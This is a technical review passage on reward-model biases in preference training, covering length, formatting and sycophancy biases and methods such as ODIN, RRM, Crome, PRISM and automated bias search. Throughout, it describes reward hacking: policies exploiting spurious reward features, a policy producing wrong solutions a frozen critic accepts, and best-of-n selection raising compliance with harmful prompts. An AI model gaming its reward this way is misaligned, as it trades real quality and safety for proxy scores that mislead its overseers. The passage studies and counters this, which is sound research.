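The pooled slope is a weighted average of two slopes. Within each prompt, the score rises by 0.010 per token. Between the prompts' averages, it rises by 0.020 per token, from 0.5 at 150 tokens to 4.5 at 350. Differences between prompts account for 80% of the variation in length, so the pooled slope is 0.2 × 0.010 + 0.8 × 0.020 = 0.018. Subtracting the pooled slope from the within-prompt slope leaves −0.008 per token.

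This can happen even when the assumption about quality is true. If the two answers to each prompt are equally good, the bias is 0.010 per token, and a perfect correction would give both answers the same reward. The method subtracts too much because it estimates the bias from average rewards across all prompts, and those averages also reflect how high each prompt's answers score in general. Preference training does not constrain that level. ODIN's decorrelation loss mixes prompts in the same way.

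The newer reward models are especially prone to this error, because their within-prompt bias is small while their pooled correlation is still sizeable. On the mathematics problems, the curve had the opposite effect and left all five models with a positive within-prompt correlation. The four newer models had started close to zero, so the fitted curve must have sloped downwards for them, and subtracting it gave longer solutions a bonus. The curve probably sloped downwards because hard problems get long solutions and low scores.

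The example also helps to explain why the curve worked in the DPO experiment, which compared answers to the same prompt too. A pooled correction is less likely to overshoot when the bias within prompts is large, and Huang and colleagues used two reward models that their own tests had shown to be strongly biased towards length. In the retest, DeBERTa had the largest within-prompt bias, and its correlation was the only one that moved towards zero without passing it.

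A simple fix is to subtract each prompt's average reward and average length before fitting. In the example, this gives a slope of 0.010, and the corrected answers tie. The probe benefits similarly because it contrasts long and short answers to the same prompts, which cancels out each prompt's general level. Lamparth and colleagues recommend a version of score correction that ignores prompt-level shifts, but they retested only the original version.

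### Choosing the strength of a correction

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Critic*, also had to choose how much to subtract, but their reward came from a critic (another name for the value model in PPO) rather than from human preferences. The critic had learned from about 563,000 automatically checked solutions to predict whether a mathematics solution would be correct. They froze the critic and trained a 4-billion-parameter policy against its predictions, without checking any more answers during training.

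This critic gave shorter solutions higher scores. Among solutions to the same problem that were all correct, or all incorrect, the correlation between score and length was −0.43. When the researchers used the raw score as the reward, responses became 73% shorter within 100 steps and the policy almost stopped reasoning.

To estimate the bias, they divided 512 checked solutions into ten groups by length and measured how the score changed from group to group, separately for correct and incorrect solutions. Because this method compares solutions with the same outcome, it doesn't require assuming that quality is unrelated to length. But it still combines solutions to different problems, and the critic's scores vary mostly between problems.

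The corrected score did not keep length stable. Li and colleagues tried several correction strengths, and responses grew shorter or longer depending on the strength. Accuracy eventually declined in every run. A run with a correction strength of 56% reached 29.2% on the 2026 problems of AIME, a mathematics competition, above the 25.0% peak of ordinary PPO with checked answers. Its accuracy then fell below that of ordinary PPO as its solutions grew longer and the share that finished within the token limit dropped from 36% at step 80 to 2% at step 250. The test has only 30 problems, so the height of the peak is uncertain, but the drop in finished solutions is clear.

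Li and colleagues stopped the drift by giving a reward of 1 to any solution whose corrected score passed a threshold and 0 to all others. A solution already above the threshold therefore gained nothing from a higher score. Average response length stayed within 13% of its starting value, and accuracy ended close to that of ordinary PPO.

Some exploitation seems to have continued. At the start, the share of solutions that earned the reward was at most one percentage point above the share that were correct. By step 300, the gap was about five points. The policy was producing more wrong solutions that the critic accepted, and length is unlikely to explain most of them because responses had become only 2% to 7% shorter. This was not yet overoptimization, because the share of correct solutions was still rising slowly, from about 52% to between 53% and 54%.

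### What a near-zero correlation certifies

Huang and colleagues conclude that their corrected rewards correlate only weakly with the targeted features, "thereby preventing reward hacking". The weak correlation can't show that reward hacking has been prevented, because a pooled correlation near zero means only that reward and length have no overall linear trend (or monotonic trend, for a rank correlation) across the responses tested. The corrected rewards could still strongly favor shorter answers to every prompt, as the four-answer example shows.

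A within-prompt correlation is a better check, but a value close to zero doesn't guarantee that quality improved. After the probe, AllenAI-Llama-8B had a within-prompt correlation of −0.011, yet its chosen answers did worse than in any other case in the retest. Skywork-Qwen-0.6B had the strongest remaining correlation after the curve, −0.228, and its chosen answers improved slightly. AllenAI-Llama-8B's original preference for shorter answers may have been partly useful, for example if the small model that wrote the answers tended to make more mistakes in long ones. In that case, removing the preference also removed some useful signal.

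The correlation also describes only the responses used to measure it. Li and colleagues fitted their correction to solutions from the starting policy, but the policy in the 56% run later wrote mostly unfinished solutions, which the correction wasn't designed for. Lamparth and colleagues prove a more general limit on what can be certified with fixed audit data. Best-of-64 is a slightly stronger test than a fixed set because it uses the answers that the corrected reward selects, but its KL divergence from the starting model is only about 3.2 nats. No one has tested the curve or the probe across KL budgets, as Rafailov and colleagues did for the length penalty in DPO.

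## Training on swapped and rewritten answers

Length heads, length penalties and score corrections all require someone to identify the spurious feature in advance. Counterfactual data augmentation can sometimes avoid this. It adds training pairs that show how a preference would change if something about the original pair were different, and otherwise leaves training unchanged. The new pairs come from swapping answers between prompts or having a language model rewrite them.

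A pair from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, can illustrate both. A user asks for a table of two possible causes of global warming. The preferred answer introduces the table, explains how greenhouse gases and land-use changes warm the planet, and ends by noting that there are other causes. The rejected answer has nearly the same table with less explanation, and refers the reader to a "Table 1" that doesn't exist. The preferred answer is better, but it is also longer, so a reward model could get this pair right by counting tokens.

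### Swapping answers between prompts

*RRM* (robust reward model; Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) starts from a causal graph with two possible routes from the answers to the preference label. One goes through a contextual signal, S, which depends on the prompt and both answers and represents how much better one answer serves the prompt. The other goes through an artifact, A, such as length, bold type or stock phrases, which depends only on the answers. A good reward model should use S and ignore A, but it can't always learn this from ordinary comparisons, because S and A may change together.

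Swapping changes the prompt while leaving the text of the answers alone. Suppose the dataset also contains a question about the themes of *The Chances*, a Renaissance comedy, with its own preferred and rejected answers. The method then adds these pairs under the global-warming prompt:

| Answers compared | Label |
|---|---|
| Either global-warming answer against either answer about the play | The global-warming answer wins |
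| The two answers about the play against each other | Tie |

Combining each original pair with answers from two other prompts in this way adds eight pairs with a winner and six ties. Singhal and colleagues' random pairing used only one such combination, which compared the rejected answer with another prompt's preferred answer.

The eight pairs with a winner balance every property of the text, without anyone having to list the properties in advance. Over the whole dataset, each answer wins four times under its own prompt and loses four times under other prompts. Long answers, answers with emoji and answers that open with a stock phrase therefore win exactly as often as they lose. A score that ignores the prompt can do no better on these pairs than giving every answer the same score.

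Liu and colleagues conclude that training on the added pairs removes the arrow from A to the label. That goes further than the pairs guarantee. Consider the reward

r(x, y) = m(x, y) · [5 + q(x, y) + 0.01 × length],

where m is 1 for an answer that is on topic and 0 for one that isn't, and q is a measure of quality that is never negative. On-topic answers beat off-topic ones by at least five points, and two off-topic answers tie, so this reward fits all the added pairs almost perfectly. It still pays one point for every 100 tokens of an on-topic answer. A policy's answers are nearly all on topic, so the policy could exploit the bonus in full.

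Training may not find a solution like this, because a bonus that applies to all answers is simpler to represent. The added pairs penalize that bonus, but the original pairs still reward it. Whether the method succeeds therefore depends on how networks learn and can't be determined from the causal graph.

### Accuracy and trained policies

Liu and colleagues trained Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google, on about 700,000 comparisons from eight public datasets. Their reward model reads two answers together and gives the probability that the first is better. Most of the added pairs would have been too easy, so the researchers ran an ordinary reward model on a random half of them and kept those where its probability was off by at least 0.2. The final dataset had 2.4 million pairs. This size implies that the ordinary model was off by that much on about a third of the added pairs, even though judging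 them only required recognizing which answers were about the question.

This filter upsets the exact balance, but the imbalance is useful. It keeps the pairs that the ordinary model got wrong because of its biases, and the preferred answers in the final data were slightly shorter on average than the rejected ones.

Average accuracy on RewardBench rose from 80.6% to 84.2%. Nearly all of the gain came from difficult chat questions (51.5% to 65.6%) and safety (78.5% to 83.9%). Accuracy on reasoning fell from 94.6% to 90.6%, so the model made about 70% more mistakes there.

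The researchers also tested artifacts they had added themselves. They put "Sure, here is the response:" in front of a random 10% of preferred answers and trained both RRM and an ordinary reward model on the altered data. They then added the same phrase to between 5% and 50% of a policy's answers and used each reward model to choose the best of 8 or 64 answers. RRM chose answers with the phrase less often than the ordinary model did. They got the same result when they used an emoji instead of the phrase. These artifacts are the easiest for the method to handle because the researchers added them at random, without regard to the prompt or the answer's quality, whereas length and formatting usually depend on both.

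For the main test, Gemma-2-9B generated five answers to each UltraFeedback prompt, and the researchers used each reward model to pick the best and worst answers for DPO. They also trained ODIN on the original data for comparison.

| Reward model | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | MT-Bench score | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 33.46% | 41.07% | 7.27 | 2,416 |
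| ODIN | 48.29% | 37.13% | 8.39 | 1,559 |
| RRM | 52.49% | 43.31% | 8.31 | 1,723 |
| RRM without ties | 51.73% | 43.24% | 8.44 | 1,722 |

RRM raised the length-controlled win rate by 19 points but the raw win rate by only two. Most of the improvement therefore came from winning about as often with answers that were 29% shorter. This is a useful gain, but its size depends heavily on how the metric corrects for length.

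Dropping the ties made almost no difference. Nearly all the benefit seems to have come from the pairs with a winner, which train the reward model to check an answer against its prompt.

Best-of-n sampling gave similar results. Going from 8 samples to 64 raised the length-controlled win rate from 36.9% to 40.5% with the ordinary reward model and from 47.7% to 62.8% with RRM. The answers RRM chose averaged 1,770 characters at both sample counts, so choosing from more samples no longer favored longer answers. The win rate was still rising at 64 samples, so the experiment ended before any overoptimization could appear.

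### Length alone against all artifacts

If removing every prompt-independent artifact helps more than removing length alone, then length was not the only problem. The DPO experiment is the closest to a fair comparison. ODIN, which targets only length, raised the length-controlled win rate by 14.8 points, or 78% of RRM's 19.0-point gain. The other 4.2 points might come from removing unidentified artifacts.

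Several differences between the methods make that interpretation uncertain. ODIN scores each answer separately, while RRM compares two answers directly, a design that Liu and colleagues chose because it performs better. RRM also used more than three times as many training pairs. ODIN's results on other datasets showed that it leaves some dependence on length, so part of the 4.2 points could still be due to length.

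The size of the gap is also uncertain. With 805 test prompts, each win rate has a standard error of up to 1.8 points. ODIN scored slightly higher than RRM on MT-Bench, but its raw win rate was six points lower. A better-controlled test would add the swapped pairs to the training data of a reward model that no longer favored longer answers to the same prompt, while keeping the architecture and the amount of data fixed.

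The result suggests that length was the largest single problem in this reward model and that everything else swapping can remove played a smaller role. But it only compares shares of an improvement under light optimization, and a later decline could have quite different causes.

### Where the prompt matters

Swapping can't remove an artifact that depends on the prompt. Suppose a user asks whether modern art is just lazy, and the reward model favors an answer that agrees. Under a question about tax law, the same answer is off topic and no longer agrees with the user, so the swapped pair doesn't train the model to stop rewarding agreement. The added pairs might even create a new prompt-dependent bias, because they train the model to reward any sign that an answer belongs to its prompt, and repeating the words of the question is an easy way to show it.

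Balancing the data also removes some useful signals, because not every sign of quality depends on the prompt. A reader can often tell, without seeing the question, that a proof contradicts itself or that a program won't run. Balanced data teaches the reward model to ignore such flaws along with emoji. Liu and colleagues suggested this as the reason a smaller RRM also lost accuracy on reasoning, from 72.3% to 70.1%.

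They raise the same concern about safety. If the rejected answer to a prompt is dangerous, the method still labels it better than a harmless answer written for another prompt, and it can label a safe answer and an unsafe one as a tie. They suggest screening the added pairs with a safety model. Safety accuracy rose in their experiment, but it fell from 77.5% to 74.7% when a later team trained RRM on UltraFeedback alone. Reasoning accuracy rose slightly in that replication, so the effects on safety and reasoning both vary by dataset.

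### Rewriting one attribute at a time

That later team, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, argued that swapping is too coarse. An answer about a play is so obviously wrong for a question about global warming that the pair teaches little about the difference between a good answer and a mediocre one. Their method, Crome, edits answers to the original question:

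1. A language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, reads the prompt and both answers and lists five attributes that should determine quality. For the global-warming pair it chose accuracy, completeness, clarity, format and conciseness.
2. It rewrites the preferred answer five times, each time making one attribute worse. In the version with degraded accuracy, greenhouse gases warm the planet by making the sky brighter. The label says that the original is better.
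3. It rewrites the rejected answer five times, each time improving one attribute. The label says that the rewrite is better.
4. It checks whether each rewrite changed only the intended attribute.
5. The method places pairs of answers, both original and rewritten, under an unrelated prompt and labels them as ties.

If Δ is the difference between the rewards for two tied answers, the loss on that pair is

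−½ [log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)],

which is lowest when Δ is zero. The researchers filtered the added pairs in the same way as Liu and colleagues and ended up with about 3.5 times as many pairs as in the original data.

This method also needs no list of spurious features, but a language model has to list the good ones. In the conference version of the paper, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2026) describe these attributes as ones the language model lists as relevant, and call them proxies for the true causes of quality.

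The ties have the same weakness as in RRM. Srivastava and colleagues give the example of a reward model that favors bullet points. They say the ties train it to reward bullet points only in answers that fit the prompt, so every on-topic answer that uses them still gets a bonus.

One of their variants avoids this problem. It rewrites the rejected answer to match the content of the preferred one, keeps its original style, and labels the rewritten and preferred answers as a tie under their own prompt. In the example, the bare table would gain the missing explanations but keep its plain presentation. This variant did best on reWordBench, which edits prompts and answers in ways that should not affect the ranking, such as adding quotation marks or paraphrasing. Ties under unrelated prompts did best on RewardBench, and the researchers chose them for the main method, partly because the rewrites never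 quite matched the content of the preferred answers.

Every version of Crome trained with ties beat the version trained without them. Ties probably matter more in Crome than in RRM because rewriting answers introduces side effects that need correcting, while RRM's other pairs are already balanced.

### Robustness and best-of-n results

The table gives accuracies for reward models that Srivastava and colleagues built on Gemma-2-9B and trained on UltraFeedback. The last row uses rewrites from Gemma-3-27B, a weaker model than Gemini.

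| Reward model | Held-out UltraFeedback | RewardBench | Safety | Reasoning | reWordBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.6% | 81.2% | 77.5% | 85.9% | 60.0% |
| RRM | 75.2% | 82.5% | 74.7% | 87.3% | 64.7% |
| Crome | 74.0% | 87.8% | 87.1% | 94.4% | 72.7% |
| Crome, weaker rewriter | – | 85.2% | 83.5% | 91.1% | 67.9% |

The three reward models do about equally well on comparisons like those they trained on, but differ on others. Crome beat RRM on 21 of the 23 kinds of edit in reWordBench, which the researchers had to reconstruct because the original was not public. Some of that advantage comes from Crome's higher accuracy before any edits. The edits reduced Crome's accuracy by 19.8% and RRM's by 21.5%, relative to each model's accuracy without edits, so Crome is only a little less sensitive to them.

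Crome's lead over RRM depends a good deal on the rewriting model. With the weaker rewriter, it shrank from 8.0 points to 3.2 on reWordBench and from 5.3 to 2.6 on RewardBench. Srivastava and colleagues take the remaining lead as a sign that the causal method adds something beyond the rewriter's knowledge. But the drop suggests that much of the benefit may come from Gemini's judgments of what makes a good answer, which RRM did not have. A fair control would train the ordinary reward model on an equal number of Gemini's judgments without the causal structure.

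A reward model's benchmark accuracy is also, by itself, a poor predictor of how good the policy trained with it will be. Lamparth and colleagues cite a study in which the reward model with the highest RewardBench score produced the weakest PPO policy.

Srivastava and colleagues therefore tested best-of-n selection on 2,985 prompts, with GPT-4 as judge. With 4 samples, Crome's choices won 28% of comparisons against RRM's and lost 14%. With 32 samples, they won 45% and lost 22%, and the remaining comparisons in both tests were ties. The ratio of wins to losses thus stayed at about two to one as the number of samples increased. Crome's record against the ordinary reward model was almost identical, which suggests that RRM's choices were no better than the ordinary model's in this test. Liu and colleagues had found a large advantage for RRM, but with different training data and a length-controlled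 metric. The conference version of the Crome paper also reports better win rates after DPO.

The safety results contain a less encouraging pattern. The researchers took harmful prompts from WildGuardTest and measured how often the selected answer complied.

| Samples per prompt | Ordinary | RRM | Crome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32.8% | 32.5% | 32.2% |
| 8 | 38.5% | 38.2% | 36.4% |
| 32 | 42.1% | 41.7% | 39.4% |

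Selecting from more samples made the answers less safe with all three reward models. From 2 samples to 32, the rate rose by 9.4 points for the ordinary model, 9.2 for RRM and 7.2 for Crome. Swapping therefore prevented almost none of the increase, and rewriting prevented less than a quarter of it. The paper emphasizes that Crome's rate is the lowest and that its lead grows.

This looks like residual overoptimization on one dimension of quality, but it may have little to do with superficial features. Refusals of harmless prompts also became rarer as the number of samples grew, so the reward models seem to score compliance higher in general. That is sensible for harmless prompts but dangerous for harmful ones, and balancing emoji or rewriting answers for clarity would not correct it.

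### Training against listed features

Rewriting can also target particular features, such as length. Kim and colleagues, who tested ODIN on OpenLLaMA-3B, trained on pairs with similar content but different lengths, and on pairs with similar lengths but different content. This produced their best policy, but their reward model was so weak that the experiment is little evidence of how the method would work with a competent one.

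*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) covers five features: length, list structure, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. The researchers first measured how often reward models disagreed with people about each one. For 100 questions per feature, GPT-4o rewrote an answer to exaggerate the feature, then rewrote the result to remove it. Comparing the two rewrites is fairer than comparing a rewrite with the original, because both carry any side effects of rewriting. Three people judged each pair, and the miscalibration rate was the share of pairs on which the reward model disagreed with the majority. The rate averaged 39.4% across four reward models.

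They then fine-tuned the models on new pairs. When neither answer in a training pair had the feature, GPT-4o added it to the rejected answer, and the other answer was still labeled as preferred. In the global-warming example, GPT-4o might fill the rejected table with needless technical terms.

Average miscalibration fell to 32.5%, so more than four fifths of it remained. The features responded very differently:

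- Vagueness fell by 22.8 points and jargon by 17.1.
- Length fell by only 3.4 points.
- Structure rose from 12.6% to 17.3%, and sycophancy from 40.6% to 44.4%.

Some of the remaining disagreement comes from sources other than bias. If people and a reward model each choose the flattering answer half the time, but their choices are unrelated, they will disagree on half the pairs even though both choose flattery equally often. The majority vote of three people is also a noisy standard. The gap between how often models and people chose the exaggerated answer, a separate measure, fell further, from 20.5 points to 10.0.

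Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute the two increases to overcorrection. Before fine-tuning, the reward models already chose flattering answers less often than people did, and chose structured answers about as often as people did. Fine-tuning hardly changed accuracy on RewardBench. The researchers did not train a policy, so we don't know whether the corrected models are harder to exploit.

The labels make overcorrection likely. Suppose the preferred answer leads by a points, and the reward model gives the added feature a bonus of b. The loss is

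−log σ(a − b),

which keeps falling as b drops below zero. These pairs therefore teach the reward model to penalize the feature, and only the rest of the data can stop the penalty from growing. A tie between two versions of the same answer, with and without the feature, would have its lowest loss at b = 0. Adding the feature to the preferred answer in half the pairs would also work against a penalty.

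*RewardExplainer* (2026) uses the same one-sided design. It generates explanations of what a reward model seems to respond to and keeps those that appear unrelated to quality. It then writes the corresponding features into rejected answers and fine-tunes the reward model on the results. The reward model may still learn to penalize these features too much, even though they are found automatically.

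### What the rewriter changes and what it passes on

All these methods assume that a language model can change one feature of an answer and leave the rest alone. Srivastava and colleagues prove that the error in the learned reward grows with the number of real quality attributes but only logarithmically with the number of spurious ones. Their proof assumes that editing a quality attribute leaves every spurious feature unchanged, but they say in the appendix that some spurious features will change along with it.

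The global-warming example shows how easily this happens. To improve the accuracy of the rejected answer, Gemini added explanations of how each cause warms the planet, which made the answer longer. To degrade the clarity of the preferred answer, it removed the same kind of explanation, although it had also listed those explanations under completeness. The check passed both rewrites but rejected an attempt to make the rejected answer more concise. The preferred answer also serves as the accurate version, even though it says that cleared land reflects less sunlight than forest, when it usually reflects more.

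Rewriting can leave a detectable trace. In the training pairs of Bharadwaj and colleagues, GPT-4o rewrote only the losing answer, so a reward model could reduce its loss by learning to score GPT-4o's rewriting style lower, regardless of which feature the rewrite was meant to add. The researchers mixed in ordinary comparisons to limit this effect, but they used the fairer double rewrite only for testing. Crome is better protected because its rewrites win when they improve an answer and lose when they degrade it.

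Rule-based edits can avoid some of these errors. *DynaCF* (2026) makes counterfactual answers through simple substitutions and standardized formatting, and leaves a training example's weight unchanged if no valid edit exists. Using rules makes the edits more predictable but limits them to surface features that someone can write a rule for, so vagueness and flattery would be hard to handle this way.

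A subtler danger is that the reward model learns the rewriter's preferences. For the global-warming answers, Gemini listed a short introductory sentence as an improvement in format, but unnecessary introductory phrases as a fault in conciseness. The format rewrite opened by announcing the table, and the label favored it. Liu and colleagues had planted the same kind of stock opening as an artifact to test whether a reward model could ignore it. The user had asked for a table, so it was the right format for this prompt, but nothing in the method would stop Gemini from favoring tables and introductions elsewhere.

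Language models do have such preferences. Bharadwaj and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as judges. The models chose the more sycophantic answer about 75% to 85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time. A model that favors flattery when judging answers may never include it when listing the attributes of a good one. But if the model treats agreeing with the user as part of clarity or completeness, Crome will train the reward model to reward agreement, and a judge with the same preference will score the result as an improvement.

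## Formatting, several features at once, and features found by search

If overoptimization continues after researchers remove length from a reward, they can list other features and remove those too. Formatting is the obvious next one, since a policy can add headings and bold text without improving the content of its answers. But a longer list helps only if it covers most of what a policy can exploit, and until recently every list contained only features that people had happened to notice.

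### How formatting gets into a reward model

*From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) measured how often a model scored a response higher than the same response with one kind of formatting removed, using 200 pairs for each kind. A model with no bias for or against the formatting would score the original higher half the time.

| Model | Bold | Lists | Emojis | Exclamation marks | Links |
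|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, as judge | 89.5% | 75.8% | 86.8% | 80.5% | 87.3% |
| ArmoRM | 98.0% | 50.5% | 55.0% | 34.5% | 27.0% |
| FsfairX | 95.5% | 68.5% | 15.0% | 28.5% | 64.5% |
| OffsetBias | 77.5% | 84.0% | 28.0% | 38.0% | 62.0% |

OffsetBias is a version of FsfairX retrained to remove several other biases. The retraining did not target formatting, but the preference for bold text weakened and the preference for lists grew by 15.5 percentage points, well beyond sampling noise. These percentages measure how often a model gives the higher reward to the response with the feature, not how large the difference is. The two responses are otherwise identical, so even a reward bonus of 0.01 points could produce a result of 100%.

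Some of these preferences come from the labels. People and GPT-4 both tended to choose responses with bold text and lists, GPT-4 usually more strongly. To find out how few biased labels can create such a preference, Zhang and colleagues removed every pair containing the relevant formatting from a preference dataset, then added pairs that differed only in formatting, with the formatted response labelled as better. When these made up 0.7% of the data, about 500 pairs at most, the reward model's preference for bold text rose from 57.5% to 88% and its preference for lists from 51% to 77.5%.

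So few pairs were enough because the rest of the data had no formatted responses to counteract the preference. Ordinary preference data include formatted responses, so biasing a normal dataset this much would probably take more than 0.7%.

Policies learned the preference easily. DPO increased the use of bold text and lists even when the reward model was trained on the filtered data. Online methods, which keep generating and scoring new responses during training, increased it further. After one round on 20,000 prompts, online DPO produced about as much formatting as offline DPO did with 60,000.

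Zhang and colleagues then adapted ODIN's two heads, counting bold words or list items instead of tokens. Bold text appeared in fewer than 2% of responses, so many training batches contained none, which left no correlation to calculate. To fix this, they grouped the pairs that contained formatting and skipped the correlation loss elsewhere. Removing both features from the reward reduced how often the model chose bold text from 89.0% to 50.5%, and lists from 92.5% to 53.0%, while barely lowering its RewardBench accuracy. Deleting all formatted responses removed the bias equally well but discarded 57% of the pairs and lowered accuracy in every category. They used the debiased model to rank existing chatbots and did not train a policy against it.

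A more recent reward model rewards formatting less. In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) tested seven kinds of formatting on Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the model that Fein and colleagues call Skywork-Llama-8B. On 512 varied prompts, it rewarded only bold text. On 64 requests for how-to guides, it also strongly rewarded lists, which may be reasonable, since instructions are often easier to follow as a list.

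### When style competes with correctness

A preference between otherwise identical responses does little harm if correctness easily outweighs it. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tests whether correctness outweighs style, using 1,327 prompts in chat, safety, mathematics and code. Each prompt has a good and a bad response, and GPT-4o rewrote both so that each exists in three styles: concise, detailed plain text, and detailed text with markdown. Comparing every good version with every bad one gives nine pairs per prompt. The good response has the richer style in the three Easy pairs, the styles match in the three Normal pairs, and the bad response has the richer style in the three Hard pairs.

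The top-ranked reward model at the time, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, scored 89.0% on Easy comparisons, 74.7% on Normal and 46.6% on Hard, which is below chance. Its Hard scores were 28.4% in mathematics and 30.7% in code.

Scores have since risen a great deal. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports 86.5% on Hard for its main 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 93.5% for a variant labelled 40M. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, September 2026) still described this series as state of the art in robustness to length and formatting. The Skywork developers selected 26 million preference pairs from a pool of 40 million, far more than most researchers can collect.

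*Patterning in Practice* instead keeps the training data fixed and changes how much each training pair counts. The researchers sample many slightly altered copies of a trained reward model. If the copies that fit a training pair better also do better on Hard comparisons, that pair gets more weight in the next training run. The researchers also choose the weights to lower performance on Easy comparisons, where style helps the model. On Gemma 2 9B, the Hard score rose by 14.2 points, the Easy score fell by 14.0, and the overall score barely changed.

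A higher Hard score can mean that style matters less or that the model has become better at recognizing correct answers. A rough calculation separates the two. Let q be the average lead of the good response over the bad one when their styles match, in standard deviations of that lead, and let s be the lead that a richer style adds. If the leads are normally distributed,

Easy score = Φ(q + s) and Hard score = Φ(q − s),

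where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Solving for q and s gives the last two columns below. The calculation doesn't use the Normal scores, but it predicts all of them to within four points.

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Lead from correctness, q | Lead from style, s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B (2024) | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 91.9% | 85.7% | 70.1% | 0.96 | 0.44 |
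| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 97.0% | 95.0% | 86.5% | 1.49 | 0.39 |
| The same, 40M variant | 97.6% | 96.9% | 93.5% | 1.75 | 0.23 |
| Gemma 2 9B, ordinary training | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% | 0.48 | 0.67 |
| Gemma 2 9B, reweighted data | 73.6% | 69.1% | 56.6% | 0.40 | 0.23 |

The 2024 Skywork model gave slightly more weight to style than to correctness. Its successor improved mostly by getting better at recognizing correct answers. The change in q alone would have raised the Hard score from 46.6% to about 80%, compared with 57% for the change in s alone. Reweighting instead cut the effect of style by about two thirds and slightly weakened the effect of correctness.

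The reweighting result needs some caution because the researchers used losses on RM-Bench to choose the weights. The reweighted model lost 1.4 points on RewardBench 2. It also did much worse on harmless questions that sound dangerous, where the good response answers and the bad one refuses. The researchers traced this to a small group of training pairs and confirmed the link experimentally.

The Hard comparisons also measure more than style. In the chat domain, the concise correct answers average 40 tokens, while the detailed wrong ones average 406 and contain a subtle error. Some of a reward model's preference for the longer answers may therefore be a preference for information. A good RM-Bench score also only loosely predicts a good policy. Across policies trained with PPO on four reward models, Liu, Yao and colleagues found a correlation of 0.55 (p = 0.07) between RM-Bench scores and performance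 on other tasks, compared with the 0.21 reported for RewardBench.

### Regularizing against several features

Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, tried to remove several features in one training run. Their method, PRISM, needs a number φⱼ for each feature of each response, such as its length or a rating of how much it flatters the user. If Δ is the preferred answer's lead in reward, the loss is

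Loss = −E[log σ(Δ − λ₁K)] + λ₂ Σⱼ ρ(r, φⱼ)².

The last term adds up the squared correlations between reward and each feature over a training batch, much as ODIN does for length alone. K measures how similar the two answers in a pair are:

K = Σⱼ αⱼ exp(−(φⱼ(w) − φⱼ(l))²/ωⱼ²),

where the weights αⱼ add up to 1 and ωⱼ sets how quickly similarity falls off. K is 1 when the answers match on every feature and approaches 0 when they differ greatly. Subtracting it makes the model work harder on matched pairs, where the listed features can't explain the label. This is sensible, but K ignores the direction of the difference. A pair in which the longer answer won gets the same treatment as one in which the shorter answer won, although only the first kind teaches the model to favor length.

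The similarity term was also very weak. The researchers never set λ₁ above 0.1, and at that value K can change a pair's influence on the reward by at most about a tenth, whereas the bias-only expert that Shen and colleagues used could change it severalfold. Any debiasing must therefore come mostly from the correlation term.

PRISM's features included length, lexical diversity (the share of words in a response that are not repeats), tone, sycophancy, creativity and helpfulness, but not formatting. GPT-4o rated sycophancy, creativity and helpfulness from 0 to 10. Helpfulness is a strange feature to treat as a shortcut because it is close to what the reward model should measure, so penalizing its correlation with reward risks overcorrection.

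On RewardBench, PRISM scored 87.8%, compared with 83.6% for an ordinary reward model of the same size. On RM-Bench it had the highest average of the models compared, 71.0%, but it scored only 46.9% on Hard comparisons, compared with 90.6% on Easy ones. By the calculation above, its lead from style is 0.70 and its lead from correctness is 0.62. For FsfairX, an ordinary reward model trained on data from the same project, the lead from style is 0.64 and the lead from correctness is 0.47. So PRISM seems to recognize correct answers better than FsfairX does, but to depend on style at least as much.

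Yet Ye and colleagues also report that PRISM's rewards had almost no correlation with length, tone or sycophancy on RM-Bench itself. A reward model can evidently show almost no such correlation and still score the wrong answer higher most of the time when that answer has the richer style. Markdown may explain much of this, since the bad response contains it in two of the three Hard comparisons. The correlation pooled across prompts may also hide a preference for longer responses to the same prompt, as it did with ODIN.

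The researchers checked the correlations for only three of their features, so it isn't clear whether training removed the correlations for the others. They tested policies with best-of-8 sampling and DPO, and PRISM's policies had higher win rates than those from ODIN and RRM. Neither test shows what happens as a policy moves further from its starting model.

Other methods correct different lists of features. *BiasReducer* (2026) covers length, verbosity, formatting, emojis and exclamation marks, confidence, hedging and sycophancy. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) covers five style features, including length and bold text. Joint correction can work on the features it targets. Fein and colleagues combined several probes with little loss of accuracy, and Bharadwaj and colleagues moved preferences for length, jargon and vagueness closer to people's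 by training on all three at once. But Lamparth and colleagues show that correcting more features doesn't solve the certification problem if researchers still check the result only on audit data. None of these methods can correct a feature missing from its list.

### Searching for biases nobody had listed

Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy automated the search for such features. They describe an attribute in ordinary language, such as "ends with a question", and have a language model rewrite responses so that one version has the attribute and the other doesn't. R is the average reward of the versions with the attribute minus that of the versions without it. J is the share of pairs in which a judge model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, picks the version with the attribute. The attribute counts as a bias if R is above zero and J is below one half.

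The rewriter has to keep each edit small and leave length and content roughly as they were, so that the search doesn't just rediscover length. It works through one topic at a time:

1. Several open language models answer a set of prompts on the topic, and the reward model scores the answers.
2. Another language model reads the answers with their scores and proposes attributes that seem more common in the high-scoring ones. The instructions don't mention bias, because that might steer it toward biases already described in its training data.
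3. The rewriter produces pairs for each proposed attribute, which give R and J.
4. The attributes with the best combinations of high R and low J survive. A language model writes variations on them, and the cycle repeats from step 3.
5. The final candidates go through a stricter statistical test on new prompts with three different rewriters, and the researchers discard duplicates and anything that people wouldn't mind.

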